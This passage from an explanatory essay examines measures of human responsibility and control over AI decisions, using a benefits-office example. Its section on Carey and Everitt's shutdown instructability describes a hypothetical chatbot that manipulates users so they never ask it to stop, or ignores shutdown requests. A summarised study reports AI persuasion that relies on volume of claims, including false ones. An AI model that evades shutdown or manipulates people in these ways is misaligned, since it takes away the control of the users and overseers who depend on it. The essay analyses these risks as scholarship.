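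The managers may have been right about causation. They were judging one incident, in which pressing the button was a but-for cause of the loss, and the supervisor thought a call to him might have prevented it. The score of zero is an ideal operator's average contribution over many alerts.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) acknowledges that an entropy average cannot be calculated for a single past event, and proposes two other measures. The first takes the probabilities a person should have reached using all the information and compares them with those they would have reached using only the system's information and using only their own. The closer the combined judgement is to the system's, the smaller the person's share of responsibility. The second rates how reasonable the person's action was by comparing its expected value with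 that of the best available action. The operator who obeyed the alert would get the top rating on this second measure, even though the milk was ruined.

The second measure has a separate problem. It uses exponentials of the expected values, so its ratings depend on the units. Checking a doubtful container costs about 737 shekels more than flushing it. Checking gets a rating of 0.48 if that difference is entered in thousands of shekels, but practically zero if it is entered in shekels.

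### More influence than is useful

Real people do not always use a system as well as they could, so Douer and Meyer tested their predictions in the laboratory. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting items based on the length of a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green light showed how the system had classified the item. The experimenters varied how well the participant and the system could tell the two kinds of item apart. A low-ability system classified 69% of items correctly and a high-ability one 87%. Each student completed 100 trials with each system, half of them for practice.

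| Participant's ability | System's ability | Score with ideal use of the system | Average score measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap appeared when weak participants had a strong system. They overestimated themselves and overruled the system too often, and this extra influence made the results less accurate than the system's alone.

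In a second experiment, 30 students with low ability used two high-ability systems. One weighed errors as the students did. The other was set to avoid missing defects so strongly that it flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of good ones. The ideal score rose from 12% with the first system to 73% with the second, and the measured score rose from 43% to 85%. How much influence a person should have therefore depends both on who is more accurate and on whether the system's designers share the person's priorities.

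Across the six conditions, predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.98, but the predictions were too low in five of them, an error that correlation does not measure. The participants were also mostly engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, which the officer does not get.

### Why influence is not control

Douer and Meyer suggest that their measure can also quantify meaningful human control, because they assume such control requires some causal responsibility. The scores of some hypothetical officers show how much the measure and meaningful control can differ. In the table, the AI is wrong in 10% of each kind of recommendation.

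| Officer | ResQu score | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 100 |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0 | 900 |
| Departs from 2%, as in the running case | 0.16 | 96 |
| Never sees the recommendations and decides every file correctly | 0.51 | 0 |
| Ignores the AI and tosses a coin | 1 | about 500 |

The officer with the coin has the highest possible score, but she cannot make any outcome match her aims. The officer who never sees the AI's recommendations scores only half as high, although the AI has no effect on her. Her decisions resemble the AI's because both respond to the same claims, and the measure doesn't count decisions that could be predicted from the AI's output.

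A score of zero does not rule out control either. If the AI makes no errors in a given week, an officer who would notice and correct any error signs all 1,000 recommendations and scores 0, the same as a colleague who never opens a file. The two would have acted differently if the AI had been wrong, but the record of that week contains no such cases. The office could learn more by giving officers some files without a recommendation, or by planting known errors and seeing who catches them.

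### Comparing a whole arrangement with its alternative

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that methods based on actual causation, or on dividing a total among contributors, tend to blame whoever contributes most. Their model starts from the decision to adopt an arrangement. The blameworthiness of using an AI with human backup is the increase in the probability of a bad outcome compared with using humans alone, or zero if there is no increase. The model can then discount this blameworthiness to allow for the time or money saved.

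The reference point matters. The benefits office's figures do not include how many errors the officer would make without the AI, so they do not allow the comparison that Qi and colleagues want. They do show that adding the officer to the AI, compared with leaving the AI to work alone, changes 20 outcomes a week but reduces errors by only 4 on balance.

For individual errors, Qi and colleagues assume an AI that decides by itself when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a human. An error is avoidable if a human working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable if not. They assign avoidable errors to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on. They assign inevitable errors to the human if the AI passed the case on, and otherwise to the AI and the designer.

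A test of this method on chest X-rays used a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. The combined system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the "doctor" alone. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had passed only 2 of the inevitable ones to the "doctor". The rules therefore assign 156 of the 158 errors to the AI and the designer.

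For 83 of those 156, however, asking the "doctor" would have made no difference. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that holding the AI responsible for them may seem counterintuitive. They justify it by the standard that an AI should always consider asking for help, which may be sensible but is not a finding about causal influence.

The model also fits the benefits office poorly, because the AI there passes every file to the officer with a recommendation. Seeing "refuse" may lead her to miss something she would have noticed on her own. The model's definitions class such an error as avoidable, so responsibility for it falls on the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism, even though the AI referred the file. The X-ray test could not reveal this problem, because it involved no actual doctor who might have deferred to the AI.

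### Influence without authority

The AI in the benefits office has a place in an official procedure, but a system can also change what people do just by talking to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with either a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Because a computer assigned the partners at random, the difference between the groups shows the effect of the choice of partner, which office records of matching decisions cannot show.

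The AI systems moved opinion more than each group of humans did. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They still trailed by 4.1 points after being coached with the AI that had beaten them.

The gap disappeared when the AI had to write at the debaters' speed and length. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

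In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the attitude experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, not officials deciding claims. The study therefore does not establish that a long, fluent justification from the AI would make the benefits officer more likely to sign, but it gives the office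 a reason to test for that.

The AI systems had no authority over the participants, who remained free to keep their opinions and their money. The influence came partly from the researchers, who had instructed the systems to persuade and told them which position to argue. Outside the laboratory, a campaign or a company would write those instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute had equal access to the best systems, suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

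## Effective control: who can steer the outcome towards their own aims

The officer who tosses a coin has the highest possible ResQu score but no control, because nothing connects her choices to whether the claimant qualifies. Engineers build that kind of connection as a loop. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. It can lose control of the temperature through a single fault, whether a stuck sensor, a wrong setting, or a broken connection to the boiler.

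*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop of the same kind. An overseer monitors the AI system, assesses the risk and decides whether to intervene, and the effects of any intervention feed into what she monitors next. Monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene successfully, she must have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the time she has.

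In the benefits office, the officer has to notice that a recommendation is wrong, decide to depart from it, and act. If the payslip that would expose the AI's mistake is in a database she cannot open, she cannot notice the mistake, however hard she concentrates. If she sees the payslip but her manager ranks officers by speed, she may still follow the recommendation. If she enters a payment and an overnight program restores the AI's refusal, her decision has no lasting effect. She is also slow to correct her own mistakes, because she learns that she signed a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals.

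### Testing the four conditions

The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight fit this loop closely. Epistemic access covers perceiving, self-control and fitting intentions cover choosing, and causal power covers acting. Each can fail while the other three hold:

- An overseer lacks causal power if the option to override an output appears for only a split second, too briefly for anyone to press the button.
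- A doctor with little experience of a disease lacks epistemic access if she cannot tell that the AI's diagnosis is wrong.
- Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles on uneventful days lacks self-control if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- A racist who oversees university admissions, and overrides the system when it ranks people of colour highly, lacks fitting intentions.

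Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. The "only if" half has apparent counterexamples. Suppose an officer favours people from her home town and overrules every refusal they receive. If the AI happens to misread that town's payslips, she reduces errors without knowing about them or caring about fairness. Sterz and colleagues can answer that she was lucky, since they present the conditions as what a person usually needs to reduce risks reliably. A harder case is an officer who doesn't care about claimants but badly wants to pass her audits. She might be as reliable as a devoted colleague, but she meets the fourth condition only if wanting to do the job well for selfish reasons counts as a fitting intention.

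The "if" half is also doubtful. An officer might spot an error, be well rested, be free to overrule the AI and want claimants to get what they are due, yet still sign late on a Friday. Self-control, as Sterz and colleagues define it, means that she can choose to overrule and would carry the choice through, but it does not guarantee that she will choose to. They also allow other considerations to outweigh a fitting intention. They could reply that her intentions did not fit at that moment, but that would make the claim true almost by definition.

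Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague in their conditions because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. They say that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they don't specify how much is enough. Their conditions can therefore help identify why an overseer is failing, but they cannot be used to predict how many errors she will catch. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which has to be measured.

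### Measuring control over errors

One way to measure effective control is to take the cases in which the human would want a different result from the one the AI recommends if she knew the facts, and count how many end with the result she would want. The officer wants to pay everyone who qualifies and nobody else, so the relevant cases are the 100 wrong recommendations a week.

Suppose she notices something odd in 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations. She confirms the error before her time runs out in 15 of those, and overrules the AI in 12 of the 15. Her control over errors is therefore 12%. She still has complete power to reject a recommendation, because her decision takes effect every time she overrules the AI.

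| Step | Errors that pass it | What could improve it | Errors corrected if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She notices that something is odd | 30 of 100 | Judging the file before seeing the AI's answer; training on known errors; clearer explanations | 40 |
| She establishes the error in time | 15 of 30 | More time; access to documents; expertise in benefits law | 24 |
| She overrules the AI | 12 of 15 | Realistic targets; no penalty for disagreeing | 15 |
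| Her decision takes effect | 12 of 12 | A working override | 12 |

The figures in the last column apply only if the other steps keep their present success rates. In that case, strengthening her right to overrule would achieve nothing, and encouraging her to be bolder could save at most three more claims a week. Helping her notice errors could save the most claims.

However, the steps are not fully independent, because they share the same 25 hours. If better explanations led her to notice 60 errors but left her no extra time to investigate, she might still establish only 15.

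Most of the remedies in the table come from Sterz and colleagues, who link 16 features of systems, people and workplaces to the four conditions. Training is the only feature they expect to help with all four. Making the overseer accountable could improve or weaken oversight. An officer who expects to explain her decisions may read more carefully, but if she has to file a report whenever she overrules the AI, she may let doubtful recommendations through. Sterz and colleagues base these links on reasoning and earlier research, and do not measure the size of the effects.

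Another remedy is to give the officer fewer files. If the office could identify 600 files that were safe to approve without her, she would have 225 seconds for each of the other 400 instead of 90. The workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggest that she might welcome this. Participants had 20 minutes to check the points an AI had awarded for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many began by checking every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. But the officer would have no control over any errors in the 600 files approved without her.

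The 12% figure also needs to be read alongside the share of correct recommendations that the officer overturns. An officer who overruled every recommendation would correct all 100 errors and score 100%, but would also reverse 900 correct recommendations. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, and researchers who study such tasks count false alarms as well as hits. The officer in the running case wrongly overturns 8 of 900 correct recommendations, or 0.9%. Subtracting that from 12% gives 11.1%, a combined score that statisticians call Youden's index. The index would be 100% for an officer with perfect control, and it is zero for one who approves everything, one who overrules everything and, on average, one who tosses a coin.

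Both numbers depend on whose aims we consider. If a manager wanted to pay as few claims as possible, he would want a different result in the 700 cases where the AI recommended paying, so the same office would give him a different degree of control.

### Control and oversight

Regulators often ask for "human oversight" when they seem to want control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue for distinguishing the two. They define control as operational measures that prevent failures, taken before or while a system runs. Oversight, in their account, either happens afterwards or is part of management and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them, or give people reasons to avoid them in future.

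A limit that stops the AI from recommending refusal when a document is missing would be control in this sense. An appeals tribunal or a yearly audit provides oversight. Some oversight is preventative, and Manheim and Homewood say that this kind needs control. For example, red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before its release, prevents failures only if someone then uses a control to fix what the testers found.

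Oversight after the event also depends on how much of the harm people can undo. A bank that spots a fraudulent transfer soon enough can reverse it. A claimant who wins an appeal after six months may receive the missing money, but not the flat she lost when she could not pay the rent. Every form of oversight also requires that someone can detect the failure.

Manheim and Homewood admit that the line between control and oversight depends on what counts as part of the system. In their example, human inspectors reject bad products from an automated production line. If the system is only the machinery, the inspectors oversee it, but if it also includes the inspectors, their work is part of how the factory controls its output. The officer's review is ambiguous in the same way because it comes after the AI has finished its work but before the claimant receives a decision. A vendor could call the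 review oversight of its product, while the department could call it control of its decisions.

Manheim and Homewood say the choice between these descriptions is up to management, but they think it matters because it can affect how people run the system. For instance, it can determine who has to document the review and check that it works, though it does not change the number of errors the officer corrects. They therefore want organisations to record, for each risk, what the human does, what has to be true for that to work and how it could fail.

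### One decision and the rules behind it

Someone might object that we should examine the department head, who decides which policy the AI applies, rather than the officer. In that case, humans may still control the outcomes.

Suppose 40 of the AI's 100 weekly errors arise because it treats irregular earnings as regular, and the head has the rule corrected. If the officer still catches 12% of the remaining 60 errors and makes about 8 of her own, she will sign roughly 61 wrong decisions a week instead of 96. To get the same result by checking files without the rule change, she would have to catch 47 of the 100 errors.

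Gaube and colleagues account for both kinds of control by dividing oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient works in the real-time layer. A designer who notices the AI's performance drifting over many scans and retrains it works in the systemic layer. A compliance officer who orders retraining because the system breaches a regulation works in a third layer. Some problems are visible only from the higher layers. For example, an officer who reviews claims one at a time cannot easily see that the AI refuses one group of claimants more often than another group in the same circumstances.

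The head also needs a complete loop. The weekly record shows 20 disagreements between the officer and the AI, but not that she was right in 12 and wrong in 8. The other 88 errors look the same in the record as correct decisions. The head could have staff re-examine a random 50 of the 980 files the officer approved. This would turn up four or five errors in a typical week, and over time the staff might see a pattern in them. Without a check like this, the head can change the rules but has little idea which ones to change. Park's tests suggested that the vendor's training may also weaken the effect of a policy change.

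Even a well-informed head cannot help a claimant whose file nobody has flagged, and the officer cannot change the rule that will misjudge the next claimant. The objection is therefore right that low control over single files is compatible with high control over the general pattern. But it is wrong if it assumes that the head's control makes up for the officer's lack of control in an individual case, or that the head has control simply by being in charge. Having two overseers can even weaken control. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be so divided between two designated overseers that neither would take it up.

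### Guiding an act and being able to do otherwise

All of this treats control as the ability to get a different result. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that there is also a kind of control that doesn't require this ability.

In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) distinguishes two kinds of control using the example of a driver who turns right. In a working car, the driver steers right and could have steered left instead. Fischer calls the actual steering "guidance control" and the power to steer elsewhere "regulative control". A second car has a hidden fault that would send it right whichever way the driver turned the wheel. As long as the driver wants to go right, the steering responds normally, so the driver has guidance control but not regulative control.

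The faulty car resembles a type of thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In the version in *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (Fischer, 1999), Jones is in a voting booth, deciding between Gore and Bush. Without his knowledge, a neurosurgeon called Black has put a device in his brain. If Jones is about to choose Bush, the device will detect a telltale brain pattern and make him choose Gore. If he is about to choose Gore, the device will do nothing. Jones thinks it over and votes for Gore without the device intervening. Fischer concludes that Jones acted freely and is responsible for his vote, though he could not have voted any other way.

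Critics answer that Jones had an alternative, because he could have shown the other brain pattern. Fischer grants this "flicker of freedom" but thinks it is too slight to matter, since Jones would not have shown the pattern voluntarily. Other philosophers go further and say that Jones could have voted for Bush. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that his capacity to choose was intact, and that we should test it by imagining situations in which nothing interferes with it. Fischer and Ravizza use similar tests, but think they show only how Jones controlled what he actually did.

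Suppose the payment software in the benefits office silently changed any payment approved against the AI's advice into a refusal. If the officer studies the documents, finds that the claimant does not qualify and refuses the claim, she guides her decision just as Jones guides his vote. But she has no effective control over the result, because she could not have secured a payment if the AI had wrongly advised refusal. Effective control is closer to regulative control than to guidance control.

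The officer in the running case has nearly the opposite problem. She can reject any recommendation, but for many files she does little to guide the decision. Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent has guidance control only if the process leading to the act is the agent's own and responds to reasons. An officer who would sign the same recommendation whatever the file contained is not responding to the reasons in the file.

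Sterz and colleagues say their self-control condition refers to guidance control, but they define it as being able to decide for any path of action. Jones cannot do that, so he would fail their condition despite having guidance control. Their definition suits oversight better than guidance control does, because an overseer who could only agree with the AI would prevent no errors.

Fischer's cases also include failures to act, which are relevant because most of the wrong decisions in the office are failures to overrule the software. In one case, a man walks past a drowning child because he cannot be bothered to help, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. Fischer holds him responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. On this view, if the software would have reversed any payment, a lazy officer who signs a wrong refusal is similarly responsible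 for not trying to overrule it, but not for the claimant going unpaid.

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the idea of responding to reasons to the automated system itself, using the example of cars that switch between human and automated driving. Its "tracking" condition concerns whether a system's behaviour follows the relevant human reasons. A benefits AI that recommended payment whenever the policy's reasons for paying applied would meet this condition well, even in files where nobody intervened. A department head would hope to have this kind of control, but an officer who wants to correct one bad recommendation still needs to be able to change it.

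### A formal definition of human control

AI researchers have long worried that a system might resist correction because correction would stop it from pursuing its goal. They call a system that accepts correction "corrigible". *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a version of corrigibility for the simplest kind of correction, a single instruction to shut down.

One example is a future chatbot trained by its developers to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users value the conversation, but others would be better off without it. The chatbot could undermine a user's control by steering the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. It could also ignore a request to stop, for instance by opening a new chat window.

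In the model, the AI acts first, the human then decides whether to ask for a shutdown, and the AI acts again. H = 0 means that the human asks, S = 0 means that the AI shuts down, and U is how good the outcome is for the human, with zero as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If anything sets the human's instruction to "stop", the AI is certain to shut down, along with any other agents it has created.
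- Vigilance: the AI ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what the human can observe, the expected value of U is lower if the AI carries on than if it stops.
- Caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down would not, on average, leave the human below the neutral level.

The third condition deals with an AI that makes itself indispensable. If the department had dismissed everyone who could assess claims by hand, staff could still switch off the benefits AI at any time, but claimants would then go unpaid. Even a vigilant human might therefore never tell the AI to stop, although it would obey.

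Carey and Everitt prove that an AI that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the human. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient AI complies. The human therefore does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and the caution condition means that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

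An AI could also benefit people by working out for itself when to stop, which Carey and Everitt call "shutdown alignment". In one version of their chatbot example, the chatbot manipulates the user's instruction and then does the opposite of what the user says, but it still shuts down whenever the user's values require it. If those values change and the user simply wants to be obeyed, the chatbot still does the opposite of what the user says. The user's expected utility is then −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down.

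They use this kind of change to test whether the human is in control. An AI is "non-obstructive" if, when what the human wants and how they behave change, the human still does at least as well as by shutting it down. Their central theorem is that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human's vigilance intact. Shutdown alignment gives no such guarantee. An AI that happens to do what people want may therefore leave them without control, because it might not follow them if they wanted something else.

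The guarantee is limited because vigilance depends on what the human can observe. Suppose that overruling a recommendation in the benefits office counts as a shutdown. The officer does not notice 70 of the errors. If she sees nothing in those files to suggest that the AI is wrong, and knows that it is right nine times in ten, signing is the better bet and not a lapse in vigilance. The clear lapses are the three files in which she established the error and signed anyway. An officer without those lapses could meet Carey and Everitt's standard while correcting only 15 errors in 100. The standard protects people from doing worse on average than they would by stopping the AI, but it does not ensure that they get the result they want in each case.

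This standard is also hard to meet. The human must be vigilant with probability one, and both vigilance and caution are defined by what is truly good for the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that developers who could specify that good could build an AI to pursue it, and would have much less need for instructions. The three earlier methods they examine produce controllable systems only under strong assumptions. One, utility indifference, compensates the AI for being shut down so that it has no reason to prevent the shutdown, but the AI may still create other agents that do not stop. Shutdown can also be hard to define, since abruptly switching off an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous.

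Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is a joint property of an AI and a particular human, so the same AI can be under one person's control but not another's. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over when rain blinds the sensors. If the owner starts using the car to transport children, that control is lost even though the software hasn't changed.

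## Moral responsibility: who can fairly be praised or blamed

Suppose the claimant who wrongly went without the benefit finds out how the office works and wants to know whom to blame. Philosophers usually require two conditions before they praise or blame a person for an outcome. The person must have acted freely and had some power over what happened (the control condition), and must have understood what they were doing (the knowledge condition). Lima and colleagues trace both conditions back to Aristotle.

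The dispute over Frankfurt's cases is about whether control requires the ability to do otherwise. This dispute matters little for the officer, because she can overrule any recommendation. It is usually harder to determine what she knew.

### The officer, the department head and the vendor

The officer signs off on 88 AI errors each week. She notices nothing odd in 70 of them, suspects 15 but runs out of time to confirm them, and knowingly signs off on the other 3.

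She can fairly be blamed for those 3. She may have a partial excuse if her manager penalises officers who disagree with the AI, but she knew each decision was wrong and could have changed it. Her blame for the 15 depends on whether she could have set a doubtful file aside. If she had to sign or overrule on the spot, she was guessing and can't fairly be blamed for guessing wrong.

In the 70 cases, her ignorance normally excuses her unless it was her own fault. An officer who spent the 90 seconds looking at her phone is not excused by having missed the payslip. If wrong refusals follow the same pattern as the 88 errors overall, there is only about a 3% chance that she knew this claimant's refusal was wrong.

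She also deserves some credit for the 12 errors she corrects, since she found and acted on each one. She deserves much less for most of the 892 correct recommendations she approves, because she would have signed many of them whatever the file contained. Overturning the 8 correct recommendations is entirely her own mistake, but she may deserve little blame for an honest mistake under time pressure.

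The department head controls the policy, the number of files and the time allowed for each. The head may not know about the errors, but that is a poor excuse if the head could have afforded to have staff re-examine a sample of approved files and never ordered it. The case for blame is stronger if the head knew that the rule on irregular earnings caused 40 errors a week and left it in place. At her usual rate, the officer misses about 35 of those, and the head would be more to blame for them than she is, despite never having seen the files.

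The vendor controlled the system's training and design. If the vendor's tests showed that the AI was right in only 60% of claims from self-employed carers, and the vendor did not tell the office, it withheld information the head and the officer needed to protect those claimants. If the vendor did tell them and the head bought the system anyway, much of the blame moves to the head. The vendor may also not have known that the office would allow 90 seconds a file.

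### A duty to prevent harm and blame for harm

A person can have a duty to prevent something without deserving blame when it happens. Philosophers call this duty forward-looking responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility concerns praise or blame for past events. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) bases forward-looking responsibility on roles. A driver must guard against collisions because she is driving, and a surgeon must guard against the harms of surgery.

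The officer has a forward-looking duty to guard against wrong decisions in all 1,000 files. She can fulfil it by reading each file as carefully as time allows, and still sign a wrong refusal. If she opened no files in a week when the AI happened to make no errors, she would have neglected this duty and would deserve blame, although no claimant lost anything.

The other parties have different duties from hers. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever deploys a system must assign a competent overseer, and that the provider must supply a system that someone can oversee. They also argue that there is a duty to postpone deployment if nobody can genuinely oversee the system. A head who set up a review that could not find most errors might therefore have failed in a duty before the officer reviewed any files.

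When something goes wrong, the person with the duty can try to justify or excuse their conduct. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and turns down so many meetings that a student loses her supervision. The leader could justify this by showing that the agent was right to put urgent commitments first. Or she could offer an excuse, admitting that her instructions should have protected the student's meetings but arguing that she could not reasonably have been expected to see the gap. She would then be conceding the fault but denying that she deserves blame. An officer who says that 90 seconds was not enough to find the error is also offering an excuse. The claimant can accept it and still ask why the head allowed only 90 seconds.

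### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

So far, blame has depended on finding someone who knew about the error, or should have known, and could have done something about it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with machines that learn, there may be no such person. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between suitable alternatives.
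2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it on those terms takes over control of it. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, sometimes after it has left the factory, so its makers cannot fully predict or check it.
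4. The operator often cannot make up for this, because the machine has better information or works too fast, or because expert supervision would cost too much.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concludes that a growing number of harmful machine actions will have nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house is responsible for the fire. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

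For the third step, he imagines a lift system that learns by trial and error how people move around a building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise average waiting times, but it could not have predicted this wait. It could not simply remove such errors either, because the system adapts by trying things that sometimes fail.

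How far this applies to the benefits AI depends on how the vendor built it. If the vendor trained the system on old claims and then stopped the training, the system no longer changes, so the office can test it before using it. Matthias would still see some loss of control, because people can discover what a neural network has learned only by observing its outputs. But the vendor can still test those outputs extensively, and could not blame the technology if it skipped the tests.

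Matthias considers having a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this "trivial solution" because, he argues, nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. The benefits office case suggests that he dismissed it too quickly. An organisation can afford to have a person check every output if each check is short enough, but the reviewer, who can overrule any output, then notices only 30 in every 100 errors.

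Matthias also has to show more than that nobody is to blame, because he accepts that outcome in another of his examples. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, and he does not think this is unjust. To show that learning machines are different, he has to argue that they will cause too many such losses for society to keep treating them as accidents, or that these losses call for blame in a way that the lost vehicle does not. He asserts that the number is growing but does not estimate it.

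### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

One reply is that the people who choose to use a system are responsible for what it does. Lima and colleagues attribute a version of this to Champagne and Tonkens, who argue that supervisors and users should take responsibility for deploying autonomous systems, particularly in war. Matthias requires that a person control the specific action that does the harm, but on this view it is enough that the person controls whether the machine is used and knows the risks.

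Matthias anticipates the point about risk in a footnote. He says that knowing that 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their optimum does not help to settle who is responsible, because it does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. But people often deserve blame for harms that they could foresee only as a probability. Someone who throws bricks from a roof into a crowded street is to blame for the injuries, even without knowing whom the bricks will hit. Similarly, a department head who knows that the AI gets 100 files in 1,000 wrong knows that some claimants will suffer, though not which ones. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings, but sets this aside as "a different point", though it could be the main point for a claimant looking for someone to blame.

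The reply works well when the deployment was careless, but less well when it was justified. Suppose officers would sign 150 wrong decisions a week working alone and 96 using the AI. The head has tested the system, warned staff about its weaknesses and given them as much time as the budget allows. Using the AI is then probably the right choice, even though some claimants will lose money they would have received under the old system. The head is responsible for the choice, but it is hard to see what the head should be blamed for. The reply therefore narrows the gap without closing it. The remaining gap is much like the case of the vehicle lost on Mars, except that the claimants did not agree to take part.

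### Responsibility within a collaboration

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, takes another approach. As Lima and colleagues summarise it, Nyholm treats the actions of such systems as part of a collaboration in which humans supervise and manage the machine. He argues against Matthias's claim that a learning machine's errors belong to the machine and not to its designer or operator. If the AI works within an activity that people set up and can stop, its mistaken refusal is also an act of the office.

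This is a good answer to an official who tells the claimant that the computer made the decision. It is less useful for deciding whom to blame. When a subordinate makes a mistake, people ordinarily ask what the manager knew and could have done before they blame the manager, so the control and knowledge conditions still apply. It is also unclear who manages the AI in the benefits office. The officer reviews its work, but the head decides what work it does and on what terms.

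*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we understand AI's agency. One is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to hold any individual responsible. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a group. Both arise in the benefits office if the vendor, the head and the officer each made defensible choices that together produced a bad outcome. The claimant could blame the department as a whole, but that requires explaining how a department can deserve blame when none of its members does, which philosophers disagreed about long before AI was used to assess claims.

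### An abundance of responsibility

Maximilian Kiener's *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and asks whether certain people could fill them just by declaring that they take responsibility. Such a declaration might create a duty to answer to the claimant. But a head who announced "I take responsibility for every refusal" would not have known about the error just because of the announcement, so it is doubtful that the announcement could make the head deserve blame for it.

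In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) later claims that many people are responsible for the harm that AI causes, even if none of them volunteers to take responsibility, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with all of them. By "responsible" he means morally answerable, that is, open to a legitimate request to explain and justify what one did. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault.

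Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through sheer bad luck, runs over a child. Most people would think badly of the driver if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can no longer avoid the accident, so he owes the family an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

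With AI, the same reasoning applies to more people. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, designs a car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car crashes because of both choices, and neither would have caused it alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. Like Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, his account leaves out anyone whose action was only a backup.

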